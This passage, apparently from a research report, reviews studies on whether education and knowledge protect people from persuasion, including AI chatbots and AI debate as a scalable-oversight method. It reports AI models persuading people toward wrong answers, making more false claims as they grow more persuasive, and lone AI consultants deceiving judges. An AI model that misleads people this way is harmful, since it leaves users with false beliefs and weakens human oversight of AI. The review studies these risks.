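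However, people may not understand a message they are shown. If only 30% of the least informed readers could follow a technical argument, their chance of changing their minds would be 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the middle group would again be the most likely to do so.

Rhodes and Wood (1992), in *Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability*, pooled earlier studies and found a similar peak for self-esteem. People with moderate self-esteem were easier to influence than those with low or high self-esteem. This supports the two-step idea, though the finding is about self-esteem rather than knowledge.

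### Recognising an opponent's argument

In Zaller's theory, people resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings only if they know enough to see the conflict (Masaryk University, *Zaller's RAS Model*). Knowing that a tax proposal comes from the other party may be enough to make someone resist it. But that knowledge does little to help them judge whether the argument is wrong, and it doesn't protect them against wrong arguments from their own side. When two sides campaign equally hard, the theory predicts that the most politically aware people will move furthest apart (*The RAS Model*).

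Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, looked at the best-informed quarter of registered voters in a 2008 survey. Among those who supported higher taxes on the rich, 84% also wanted few or no limits on abortion, compared with 27% of the rest. The two issues have no obvious logical connection, and Zaller suspects that well-informed people mostly learn which opinions go together from political leaders they trust. He acknowledges that the same pattern could arise if people reasoned for themselves from shared values.

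### The sophistication effect

Knowledge may also give people more material for defending what they already believe. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) therefore predicted a "sophistication effect", in which politically knowledgeable people reason in a more biased way.

The researchers ran two experiments with 126 and 136 students from introductory politics courses. They measured political knowledge with a 17-question quiz and compared the top third of scorers with the bottom third. The students read arguments about gun control and affirmative action from real organisations, such as the National Rifle Association. In one task they rated the strength of four arguments for a policy and four against it. In another they picked eight arguments to read from a set of 16, knowing only which organisation had made each one. The researchers asked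 the students to be even-handed and told them they would have to explain the issue to other students.

The most knowledgeable third of students consistently rated arguments for their own side as stronger. The least knowledgeable third showed little or no such bias in three of the four tests, but were about as biased as the top third in the fourth. When they could choose what to read, the most knowledgeable students took 70–75% of their arguments from organisations they agreed with.

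Knowledgeable students and those with strong views also spent 25–50% longer on arguments they disagreed with. When the second group of students listed their thoughts, they mostly criticised opposing arguments, and the knowledgeable students did so more than the others.

A good reviewer should read an opposing argument slowly and look for flaws. But readers scrutinised arguments for their own side less, so they would be more likely to accept a wrong one. Taber and Lodge recognise that some of the scepticism towards opposing arguments may be reasonable, since someone who has thought hard about gun control has grounds to trust their own view over a lobby group's claims.

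The most knowledgeable students also ended up with more extreme views, although the changes were modest. According to the published regression, a student in the top third for knowledge who started at 75 out of 100 on support for affirmative action would finish at about 80 after rating the arguments. The bottom third moved almost as much on that task. Judging by the published standard errors, the top third clearly polarised more than the bottom third in only two of the four comparisons.

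Every student read arguments, so the experiments had no comparison group to show how much views would have shifted without them. The students who treated the two sides most unevenly did polarise most, as the theory predicts. But there is no agreed right answer to questions such as whether affirmative action is a good policy, so the experiments can't show whether knowledge made anyone more or less accurate.

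### Reading unwelcome data

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, used a task with a right answer. In spring 2013 they showed 1,111 US adults a small table of results from a made-up study. For some people the study tested a skin cream, and for others a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers could reverse the right answer by swapping the column headings, without changing the numbers.

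*Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example of this kind of table:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without it, so the data favour gun control. But a quick reader sees that crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and only 107 without it, and concludes that gun control increases crime.

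Most people (59%) got the task wrong. Kahan and colleagues also measured numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and a habit of using it. Among roughly the most numerate tenth, 75% read the skin cream data correctly, but only 57% did so with the gun data.

Politics made more difference to people with high numeracy. People with low numeracy were 25 percentage points more likely to find the right answer about guns if it suited their politics. For people with high numeracy, the gap was 45 points. The 20-point difference between these gaps is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 36 points.

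Numeracy helped people read data correctly mainly when they liked the right answer, which widened the political gap. It didn't make them worse at reading unwelcome data. Highly numerate conservatives were an estimated 3 percentage points more likely to read unwelcome data correctly than less numerate conservatives, and highly numerate liberals were 11 points more likely than less numerate liberals, though either difference could be chance. When the data were welcome, the advantage was 21 points for conservatives and 32 for liberals.

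Kahan and colleagues explain this by arguing that people accept the tempting answer when it suits their politics and look harder when it doesn't. Numerate people who look harder are more likely to find the right answer. An overconfident official who accepts an AI's advice unchecked because she already agrees with it would be making a similar mistake.

They also argue that this behaviour can make sense for an individual. One person's view of a gun law has almost no effect on whether it passes, but they could lose friends by holding a view those friends reject.

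### The numeracy result has not held up well

In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) repeated the test in January 2022 with 2,355 Americans, about twice as many as in the original. Kahan had suggested that earlier replications failed because their samples were small and unrepresentative. Stagnaro's team therefore used a nationally representative panel, which one of the original researchers confirmed was suitable. The team kept the numbers from the original table but used five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation.

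People did show political bias, and were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped just as much with unwelcome data as with welcome data (the regression coefficients were 0.110 and 0.111). On gun control, the original topic, politics affected the more numerate half less than the less numerate half (2 points versus 19), though the difference could be chance. One of the paper's confidence intervals doesn't contain its estimate and must be a misprint, but this doesn't affect the comparison between welcome and unwelcome data.

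Most other attempts to reproduce the original result have also failed. Stagnaro counted one independent team that reproduced it, six that failed to, and three that had mixed results. Nurse and Grant (2019) reproduced it in *I’ll See It When I Believe It*, using data about climate change with an Australian sample. One of the failures was *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, in which Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) found no sign of political bias of any kind when 1,114 people read data about the pandemic. Stagnaro's own result deserves more weight than this count, which treats small and large studies alike.

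*Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication* (McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook, 2023) also found very little motivated reasoning across a range of scientific controversies. Basic science knowledge was the most consistent predictor of people's beliefs about science, and people who reasoned better tended to hold more pro-science beliefs.

These results are a serious problem for the claim that numeracy makes political bias worse. They are weaker evidence against Taber and Lodge, who measured political knowledge, because someone can be good with numbers and still not know which party supports a proposal.

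### Do different groups move together?

*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022) draws on many experiments that randomly assign some people to read an argument and others to read nothing. It concludes that nearly everyone moves at least slightly towards the information they receive, and that backlash, in which an argument pushes people the opposite way, is "rare to nonexistent". In a 2019 draft of the book, people with more and less education moved by about the same amount. The effects are typically small, around 5 percentage points, and only a third to a half of the effect remains after ten days.

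In one of the experiments, Coppock and two collaborators used an opinion piece by Senator Rand Paul proposing a flat income tax of 14.5%. They tested it on about 1,000 ordinary people from Mechanical Turk and on a group of policy professionals, including political staffers, journalists and lawyers. Democrats and Republicans in both samples moved towards the flat tax by between half a point and a full point on a seven-point scale. The piece moved the professionals even though Coppock thinks it lacked strong evidence.

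But a group that moved a full point would have moved twice as far as one that moved half a point, so expertise could have a meaningful effect even if the shifts are called "similar". The comparison also depends on whether change is measured in points or relative to the starting level. Between 2001 and 2017, support for same-sex marriage rose by 30 points among Democrats and 19 among Republicans, but relative to its starting level, it rose by 70% among Democrats and 90% among Republicans.

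Coppock presents his findings as evidence against the theories of Zaller, Taber and Lodge, and Kahan. The lack of backlash does count against their predictions that backlash is common. Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive* (2025), a separate study with more than 9,000 ratings of arguments, also found little backlash. About 30% of attempts at persuasion succeeded and about 11% backfired, a backfire rate that measurement error alone could explain.

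However, knowledgeable people could resist an argument without backlash. If they moved 1 point toward it and everyone else moved 5, neither group would have moved away from it. Only Coppock's stronger claim, that groups move by about the same amount, conflicts with the idea that knowledge reduces acceptance.

People can also dislike an argument and still be influenced by it, so the low ratings that students in Taber and Lodge's study gave opposing arguments don't prove that those arguments had no effect. Coppock measures the effect better, by comparing the views of people who read an argument with the views of people who didn't.

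### Three predictions about wrong arguments

Knowledge might help people detect wrong arguments, merely strengthen their existing views, or make little difference. Suppose people with little knowledge move 10 points towards any argument they read. The table shows how far knowledgeable people might move under each of these three predictions. All the numbers are invented, and "welcome" means the argument supports what the reader already believes.

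| Argument | Knowledge helps detection | Knowledge strengthens existing views | Knowledge changes little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and welcome | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| Right and unwelcome | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Wrong and welcome | 4 | 13 | 10 |
| Wrong and unwelcome | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If an experiment used only wrong arguments that its readers disliked, it couldn't show whether knowledgeable people were spotting the errors or defending their existing views, because they would move 4 points in either case. Adding right arguments that readers disliked and wrong ones that they liked would distinguish these explanations. If knowledgeable people moved only 4 points in all four rows, they would be discounting arguments indiscriminately, much as the national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' study seemed to do.

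A decisive experiment would need a factual question with a known answer, both right and wrong arguments that readers would welcome or resist, a group that read no arguments, and a check that readers understood what they read. Taber and Lodge varied whether arguments were welcome but not whether they were right. Kahan's and Stagnaro's teams used questions with right answers and varied whether people would welcome those answers, but neither team included arguments for the wrong answer. Stagnaro's result fits detection best, though the table gave people everything they needed to solve the problem, while many arguments depend on facts the reader isn't given.

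Knowledge may also help people detect errors only if they look for them, and they may look mainly when they dislike the conclusion. Knowledgeable people would then move 4 points towards wrong, unwelcome arguments, and 10 points towards wrong, welcome arguments and all correct ones. This is close to Kahan's explanation of when people check arguments. If this explanation is right, experts are most vulnerable to wrong arguments for things they already believe.

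## Are educated and politically informed people less moved by AI arguments?

Some experiments on AI persuasion are large enough to show whether graduates or politically informed people change their minds less than others. But researchers have mostly used them to compare models and ways of arguing, so there are few estimates of how persuasion varies with education or political knowledge. Most of the experiments also concern political opinions, which have no right answer, so they can show whose opinions changed but not whether those people were misled.

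### What knowing the issue changed

The clearest estimate comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The AIs ranged from ChatGPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human persuaders included members of the public, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. A control group chatted about something non-political.

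In the first two experiments, the AIs moved people about 14 points more than the control chat did. The debaters moved people about 8 points, even though the researchers had paid the debaters to prepare and let them choose the issues. Only about 2 points of the AIs' effect remained five to ten months later.

Of the 14 listener characteristics the researchers tested, two clearly changed the AI's lead over human persuaders: how far people already agreed with the policy and how much they knew about the issue. The AI led by 7.0 points among people who knew less and by 5.4 points among people who knew more. The main text gives no interval for the 1.6-point difference, but the p-value is below 0.001, which implies a 95% confidence interval no wider than about 0.6 to 2.6 points.

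This estimate measures how much more the AIs moved people than the human persuaders did, and two different patterns could produce it. Informed people may have resisted every persuader. In that case, the AIs might have moved the less informed by about 16 points and the more informed by about 12, while the human persuaders moved them by 9 and 7. Or the AIs may have moved both groups by 14 points, while the human persuaders did better with informed listeners. Knowledge would have protected people from the AIs only in the first case, and even then the AIs would have moved informed people more than the debaters moved people on average.

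If informed people did move less, it may be because they had already heard more of the arguments, rather than because they were better at spotting false claims. The AI's lead seems to have come largely from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and messages of about 50 words, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters the researchers had coached on its methods (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Someone who follows the issue will already know some of those 37 claims, so the conversation gives them less reason to change their mind.

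The main text reports no estimate for education. If education was one of the 14 characteristics, it did not significantly change the AI's lead over the human persuaders, but both could still have persuaded graduates less than other people.

### Why the largest experiments don't settle the question about education

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the biggest study in this field. It collected 76,977 responses from UK adults who either discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 LLMs or were in a control group. The strongest models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, all from early 2025 or before.

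The researchers recorded participants' education and political knowledge, but the main text doesn't report whether people with more of either were persuaded more or less, and the supplement's table of contents lists no such comparison. There may still have been a difference.

Two other results in the *Science* study are weak evidence on this question. First, the researchers reweighted their sample to match the UK census on age, sex and education, and the main results barely changed. That rules out only a very large effect of education. Suppose, using invented figures, that graduates made up 55% of the sample but 35% of the population, and that their views moved 5 points less than everyone else's. Reweighting would then raise the average effect by only 1 point.

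Second, tailoring the arguments to each person added little. In two of the three methods tested, the models had information about people's education and political knowledge as well as their views. Across all three, personalization raised the effect by 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), from a base of 8.5. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as support for theories in which people respond to messages in much the same way.

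The small benefit from personalization doesn't rule out a large difference by education. Tailoring helps only if different arguments work best on different people. If graduates were harder to persuade with every argument, the AI would gain nothing from knowing who was a graduate.

In two earlier experiments, run in May 2024 and reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues had GPT-4 argue against participants' views. About 1,860 Americans took part in the experiment on immigration and about 1,820 in the one on whether teachers' political opinions belong in the classroom. If political knowledge mainly helps people defend what they already believe, as the sophistication effect implies, informed people should have been especially hard to persuade in these experiments.

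Attitudes moved by about 2.5 to 4 points on average. The researchers tested hypotheses about four methods of persuasion: a single general message, a single message tailored to the reader, a six-turn argument, and a six-turn interview that drew out the person's own reasons to change. None of the other three was clearly better than the general message. Because the hypotheses weren't about differences between readers, these averages don't show whether politically informed people moved less.

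### When the AI argues for a wrong answer

In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion towards wrong answers in a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some questions were trivia, some paired a real answer with an invented one, and some asked for forecasts about the next two weeks, such as a comparison involving New York's temperature.

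In February 2025, 1,242 Americans took the quiz, some alone and others while chatting with a persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The quiz takers knew that the advice might not be helpful, and the most accurate won a £10 bonus, twice the basic payment.

| Condition | Correct answers |
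|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% |
| Claude argues for the right answer | 82.4% |
| Human argues for the right answer | 78.0% |
| Claude argues for the wrong answer | 55.1% |
| Human argues for the wrong answer | 62.4% |

Claude's wrong arguments lowered quiz takers' accuracy by 15.1 points, and its right arguments raised accuracy by 12.2 points. But the right arguments worked better relative to how far accuracy could move in each direction. They corrected a net 41% of the answers people would have got wrong alone, while the wrong arguments made people miss a net 22% of the answers they would have got right. So the quiz takers were somewhat selective, though Claude may also have argued less well for false answers.

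Participants had trouble telling when they had been misled. Those who chatted with Claude were 78.9% confident in their answers on average, compared with 66.5% for those who worked alone. But averaged over right and wrong arguments, the Claude group was correct only about 69% of the time, no better than the other group. About 91% of the Claude group thought they were talking to an AI, so recognising that was not enough to protect them.

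Claude's advantage over human persuaders shrank by about a point with each question. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that people may have grown used to Claude's style or become more sceptical. But the measure combines agreement with right and wrong arguments, so people may have been giving less weight to both.

Being able to answer a question alone seems to be weak protection against Claude's wrong arguments. In one check on the results, the researchers removed 12 of the 54 questions because over 90% of people who worked alone got them right. The harm from the wrong arguments then fell from 15.1 to 10.9 points. These averages imply that the harm on the 12 easy questions was about 30 points, so people gave up nearly a third of the answers they would otherwise have got right.

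The comparison exaggerates the difference between easy and hard questions, because the "wrong" side of a forecast sometimes turned out to be right. People may also have answered some easy questions by recognising a familiar name, which is much shallower than a doctor's knowledge of skin lesions. Still, people abandoned many correct answers to easy questions, so knowing enough to answer correctly was not enough to resist a wrong argument.

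The May 2025 version of the paper gives no estimate by education or self-rated knowledge. The researchers list educational background and familiarity with AI among the questions for future work. The quiz measures how people respond to a false argument on average, but we can't yet tell from it whether graduates respond differently.

### How large a difference could these experiments have found?

An experiment can be large enough to measure an average effect and still be too small to compare groups. If researchers split the sample into two equal halves, such as graduates and non-graduates, the standard error of the difference between the halves is twice that of the average effect. To have an 80% chance of finding a real difference, they need it to be about 2.8 standard errors:

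smallest difference likely to be found ≈ 2.8 × 2 × standard error of the average effect

In the quiz experiment, the standard error of the harm from Claude's wrong arguments was 2.6 points. The experiment could therefore reliably detect a difference by education only if it was at least about 15 points, as large as the harm itself. A difference was likely to show only if education protected one half of the sample almost completely, or if one half was harmed more than twice as much as the other.

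The other figures in this table are rougher. For the *Science* study, the precision of the personalization estimate implies that researchers could detect a difference of about 0.3 points between two halves of the people who talked to an AI. But they would also have to adjust for the change in the corresponding half of the control group. If controls made up a tenth of the sample, this adjustment would raise the smallest detectable difference to about 1 point.

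| Experiment | Average effect (points) | Smallest difference by education likely to be found (points, rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025: political opinions | 9.4 | 1 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: AI's lead over people | about 6 | 2 or less |
| Argyle and colleagues: each political issue | 2.5 to 4 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| Schoenegger and colleagues: wrong answers | 15.1 | 15 |

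The estimates would be larger if the groups were unequal in size. They suggest that the *Science* study could settle whether education makes a meaningful difference to political persuasion, because it could detect even a reduction of about a tenth in the persuasive effect. The experiments by Argyle's team could detect only a difference nearly as large as the whole effect, so a finding of "no significant difference by education" from a sample that size would be very weak evidence that education makes no difference.

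The experiment that best measures persuasion towards falsehood has the least statistical power to compare groups. It would need roughly nine times as many participants to detect a 5-point difference by education.

### Knowledge of AI and trust in science

A study from China estimated how several kinds of knowledge and trust affect persuasion, but not how education does. Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, had 813 people discuss genetically modified food with a chatbot based on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from late 2024. Attitudes towards the food rose from 3.77 to 4.62 on a seven-point scale. Since 94% of participants had some college education, the sample could hardly have shown whether education matters.

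The researchers separately analysed the 556 people who saw the food as risky and the 257 who viewed it more favourably. The table shows how much larger or smaller the change in attitude was for each extra point of self-rated AI knowledge, experience with AI or trust in scientists, all measured on seven-point scales. The 95% confidence intervals in brackets come from the published standard errors.

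| Characteristic | People who saw the food as risky | People who viewed it favourably |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of AI | +0.17 (0.01 to 0.33) | −0.11 (−0.27 to 0.05) |
| Experience with AI | −0.22 (−0.38 to −0.06) | −0.11 (−0.32 to 0.09) |
| Trust in science | −0.03 (−0.12 to 0.06) | −0.17 (−0.30 to −0.04) |

Among people who saw the food as risky, those who rated their knowledge of AI higher changed their minds more, while those with more experience of AI changed their minds less. According to the abstract, trust in science also reduced persuasion in this group, but the study's estimates show no clear effect. Trust was associated with smaller changes only among people who saw the food favourably and in the sample as a whole.

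Xi and colleagues suggest that understanding AI makes people more receptive to it, while using it exposes them to its mistakes. Another explanation is that people who started with lower attitude scores had more room to rise. In the group that saw the food as risky, people who claimed more knowledge of AI started with lower scores, and people with more experience of it started with higher ones. In all six comparisons in the table, characteristics associated with higher starting scores were also associated with smaller gains, and vice versa. This pattern would appear even if knowledge and experience had no effect on how people judged the chatbot's arguments.

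Smaller changes would not be evidence of protection here, because the chatbot's argument was mostly accurate. It mostly presented the scientific consensus that approved genetically modified food is safe, and a check traced 88% of its factual claims to credible sources. Someone who moved less because of experience with AI may have been giving less weight to all advice, good or bad, as the national security professionals did.

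### Why more persuasive AIs made more false claims

Political persuasion and persuasion towards falsehood overlap, because an AI can use false facts to argue for a reasonable policy. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues used another LLM to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings of a sample agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. About 81% of the claims were accurate, but the methods that made the AIs more persuasive usually made them less accurate.

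| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points on average, compared with a basic prompt | 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
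| Training on earlier conversations that had persuaded people (open models) | +0.3 points, possibly chance | +4.9 points |

The method in the last row didn't reduce accuracy, but it didn't make the models more persuasive either. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points, and that 30% of the AI's claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

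Persuasion rose with the total number of claims, by about 0.3 points for each extra one, and the false claims do not seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told a version of Llama 3.1 to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Plausibly, a model pressed to supply more facts runs short of accurate ones and adds inaccurate ones.

Even informed listeners may miss more false claims when an AI makes more claims overall. The most persuasive conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, about 7 of them false, while an average conversation contained 5.6 claims, about 1 of them false. Suppose an informed listener catches half of all false claims and an uninformed listener catches one in ten (invented figures). The informed listener would miss three or four false claims in one of the most persuasive conversations, while the uninformed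 listener would miss about one in an average conversation. Knowledge would still help the informed listener, but not enough to make up for the larger number of false claims.

People also have little time to check what the AI says. In the 2026 experiments, 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation works out to one every 23 seconds, including the time people spent typing. Someone who knows the subject can reject a claim that contradicts something they remember, but they can't look up the rest at that pace. Even if they caught every false claim, they could still be misled by a one-sided selection of true ones.

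Listeners in those experiments showed little sign of catching false claims. Their sense that a persuader had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues report that listeners felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, and that the two were about equally persuasive. These figures cover all listeners, so those who knew most about an issue may have done better. But the results make it unlikely that the 1.6-point difference by knowledge came mainly from informed people noticing false claims.

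## Do judges who know the subject do better when AIs argue before them?

An AI that makes 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation leaves a listener almost no time to check them. A second AI could look for the false ones and point them out. This is the idea behind debate, in which two AIs or people argue for opposing answers before a judge. Researchers study debate mainly as a form of scalable oversight, which lets people supervise AI systems on work they could not judge unaided. If debate worked perfectly, the judge would need very little expertise.

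### How a debate and a consultancy work

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used questions about science-fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. The debaters had read the story, but the judge had not. A debate went as follows:

1. The judge read the question and said how likely each answer seemed.
2. Each debater wrote an opening statement for an assigned answer, without seeing the other's statement.
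3. The judge commented, asked questions and updated the probabilities.
4. The debaters replied in turn, and the judge chose to stop or to continue for another round.

A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story. The software highlighted the quotations so the judge knew they were genuine.

The alternative was consultancy, in which one person argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time. This consultant could write twice as much per turn as a debater, so judges could get as much argument and evidence per round as in a debate. But nobody contradicted the consultant, so the judge had to find any errors by asking questions.

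The judge's score depended on how much probability they finally gave the right answer:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)

The scoring rewarded judges for being honest about their doubt. A judge who stopped at once and said 50% scored −1. Putting 90% on the right answer scored −0.15 before the penalty for length, and putting 90% on the wrong one scored −3.32.

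### Why a lie might be harder to defend than to expose

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate as a safety method. In this version, two AIs each choose an answer, which may be the same one. Each tries to win, and the judge rewards whichever said the most useful true things. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, an AI trained on many debates should learn that being honest is the way to win.

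"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One AI suggests Alaska, and the other suggests Bali, which is warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller doesn't need to know about passport services in advance, because each AI has a reason to bring up whatever the other leaves out.

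A debate can also narrow a question until the judge can answer it. Suppose an AI states how many prime numbers there are below 2²⁰ (about a million). It also has to say how many are in the lower half of that range. If its total is wrong, its count for at least one half must be wrong, and the other AI points out which. They then split that half the same way, and after 20 splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime.

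In complexity theory, a judge limited to quick calculations can use debate to settle any question in a class called PSPACE, provided both sides play perfectly. A judge who only checks one AI's answer can settle only questions in NP, a class widely believed to be much smaller. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and say that experiments are needed to find out whether debate works with human judges.

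Their doubts about human judges mostly concern what the judge knows and believes. A judge who already believes a false statement may not give it up, whatever the other side says. A debate about an advanced proof may end in a step that is short but uses concepts the judge has never met. They suggest that judges are good enough above some threshold of ability, and that people might reach it through selection, instruction or practice. Expertise could matter a great deal below such a threshold and very little above it.

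### "Expert" usually means someone who has read the text

In most of the debate experiments, an "expert" is a person or AI with access to the story being debated, and a "non-expert" is one without it. These experiments therefore don't compare people who have professional training with lay people. The researchers chose obscure science-fiction stories partly so that judges couldn't already know the answers.

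The AIs of 2018 were worse than people at most tasks, so Irving and colleagues proposed giving the debaters information that the judge lacked, to imitate a future AI that reasons better than its judge. But lacking information is different from lacking training, because a debater can supply missing information by quoting it but can't give the judge years of practice.

The patient with the harmless mole could see the photograph as well as his doctor could, but he didn't know that many harmless moles are asymmetric too. A second AI could tell him so, but the first could deny it, and he would have to decide which to believe. Unlike the argument about primes, this one doesn't end in a step he can check himself, unless one of the AIs can show him a source he has reason to trust.

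### What human judges gained from arguments

In the first experiments with human judges, debate did not help them answer questions. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave judges one written argument for each answer. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments. Professional writers rather than AIs wrote the counter-arguments, and they earned a larger bonus for persuading a judge of a wrong answer.

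The 16 judges in the follow-up judged each question twice, with up to five minutes each time, and could look at the story. Without the arguments, they answered 74.8% of questions correctly and 17.5% wrongly. With both rounds of arguments, they answered 72.2% correctly and 20.7% wrongly. They abstained on the rest. When the researchers rewarded abstaining more strongly, the arguments made no difference to how often judges were wrong. All of these differences could be due to chance.

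In the follow-up, even the judges who saw no arguments got the passages that the debaters had picked out, because the first experiment had shown that these passages helped. The written arguments added nothing to this well-chosen evidence.

Michael and colleagues got a better result by hiding the story from the judge and using stronger debaters. Most of their 19 participants were members of New York University's debating team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The judges needed to see only about 3.5% of the story in an average debate.

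The judges also served as debaters, and most had experience of competitive debating, so unlike typical lay people they were trained in argument, though not in the subject. The top two judges were right in all 36 debates they judged. That may reflect skill, but if every judge had an 84% chance of being right in each debate, someone who judged 18 debates would have a perfect record about one time in 23. With up to 19 judges, a couple of perfect records would not be very surprising.

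Even with this background, judges were often too confident. In consultancies with a human consultant, their average score was −1.24, worse than the −1 they would have got by answering 50% and stopping immediately. In debates between people, it was −0.89, only slightly better. Judges were usually right, but their confident mistakes lowered their scores a lot. About a third of the mistakes in debates came when judges stopped too early, either after one round or just after changing their minds, which left the debaters no chance to correct them.

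In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 model. They used the same collection of questions. They trained their 21 human judges and selected them for agreeing with one another and explaining their decisions well.

| What the judge had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% |
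| Consultancy | 78% |
| Debate | 88% |
| The full story (from an earlier study) | 89% |

Debate seems to have closed nearly all of the gap between judges with and without the story. But Khan and colleagues took the 89% figure from the study that created the questions, and their own experiment used only the questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. Judges with the story would probably have scored higher on those.

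Of the judges who answered a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. When Khan and colleagues used LLMs as judges, the LLMs chose the right answer more often with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, because prose of any kind helped the side defending the wrong answer. Like the results of Parrish and colleagues, this suggests that the judges benefited more from the evidence the debaters found than from their arguments. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without a way to verify quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right.

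### When the only advocate is wrong

Average accuracy in consultancy doesn't show how well judges do when the consultant argues for the wrong answer, which is the case that matters most here. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were correct 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. GPT-4 lied badly, and judges who caught it lying could infer which answer was right.

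Khan and colleagues show only in a chart how often judges were right when the consultant argued for the wrong answer, but their reported averages narrow the possible range. If judges were right 88% to 100% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer, they must have been right 56% to 68% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the consultant was arguing for the wrong answer and the judge failed to get the key evidence out of it. A judge who hears no contrary evidence can't tell whether there is none or the consultant is hiding it.

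The lowest figure comes from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), in which 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, with GPT-4o as debater or consultant. The AI could cite sources that the researchers supplied. Calculations from the published results show that when the consultant argued for the wrong answer, 61% of judges' answers were right before the session and 37% were right after it.

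| Who argued | Correct in debate | Correct in consultancy | Correct when the consultant was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% | 60% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% | 87% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% | 56–68% (estimate) |
| GPT-4o (Rahman and colleagues) | 70% | 60% | 37% (calculated) |

The rows show that people can do worse than guessing when they hear an advocate for the wrong answer and no opponent. Because the questions and judges differ between rows, we can't conclude that GPT-4o was more deceptive than the others.

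Consultancy experiments also make a lone AI adviser look worse than most are, because the consultant is wrong half the time and most AI advisers are right more often than that. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant was right. If those rates held, judges would get more answers right with a lone consultant than with a debate whenever the consultant was right more than about 70% of the time. For the human consultants in the study by Michael and colleagues, that threshold is about 86%. Judges would still catch more of the consultant's mistakes with a debate, but they would sometimes reject right answers as a result.

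### Judges with mainstream and sceptical views of COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people who held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of them, so the study compared beliefs rather than expertise. Before any argument, the mainstream group judged 64% of claims correctly and the sceptical group 61%, which suggests that both groups knew about the same amount about these particular claims. The researchers point out that someone who rightly believes masks work may reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

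The two groups responded differently to a lone consultant. The table covers only sessions in which the consultant disagreed with the judge's first answer.

| Judges | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 77.5% | 60.5% | 17 points |
| Sceptical views | 72.1% | 39.1% | 33 points |

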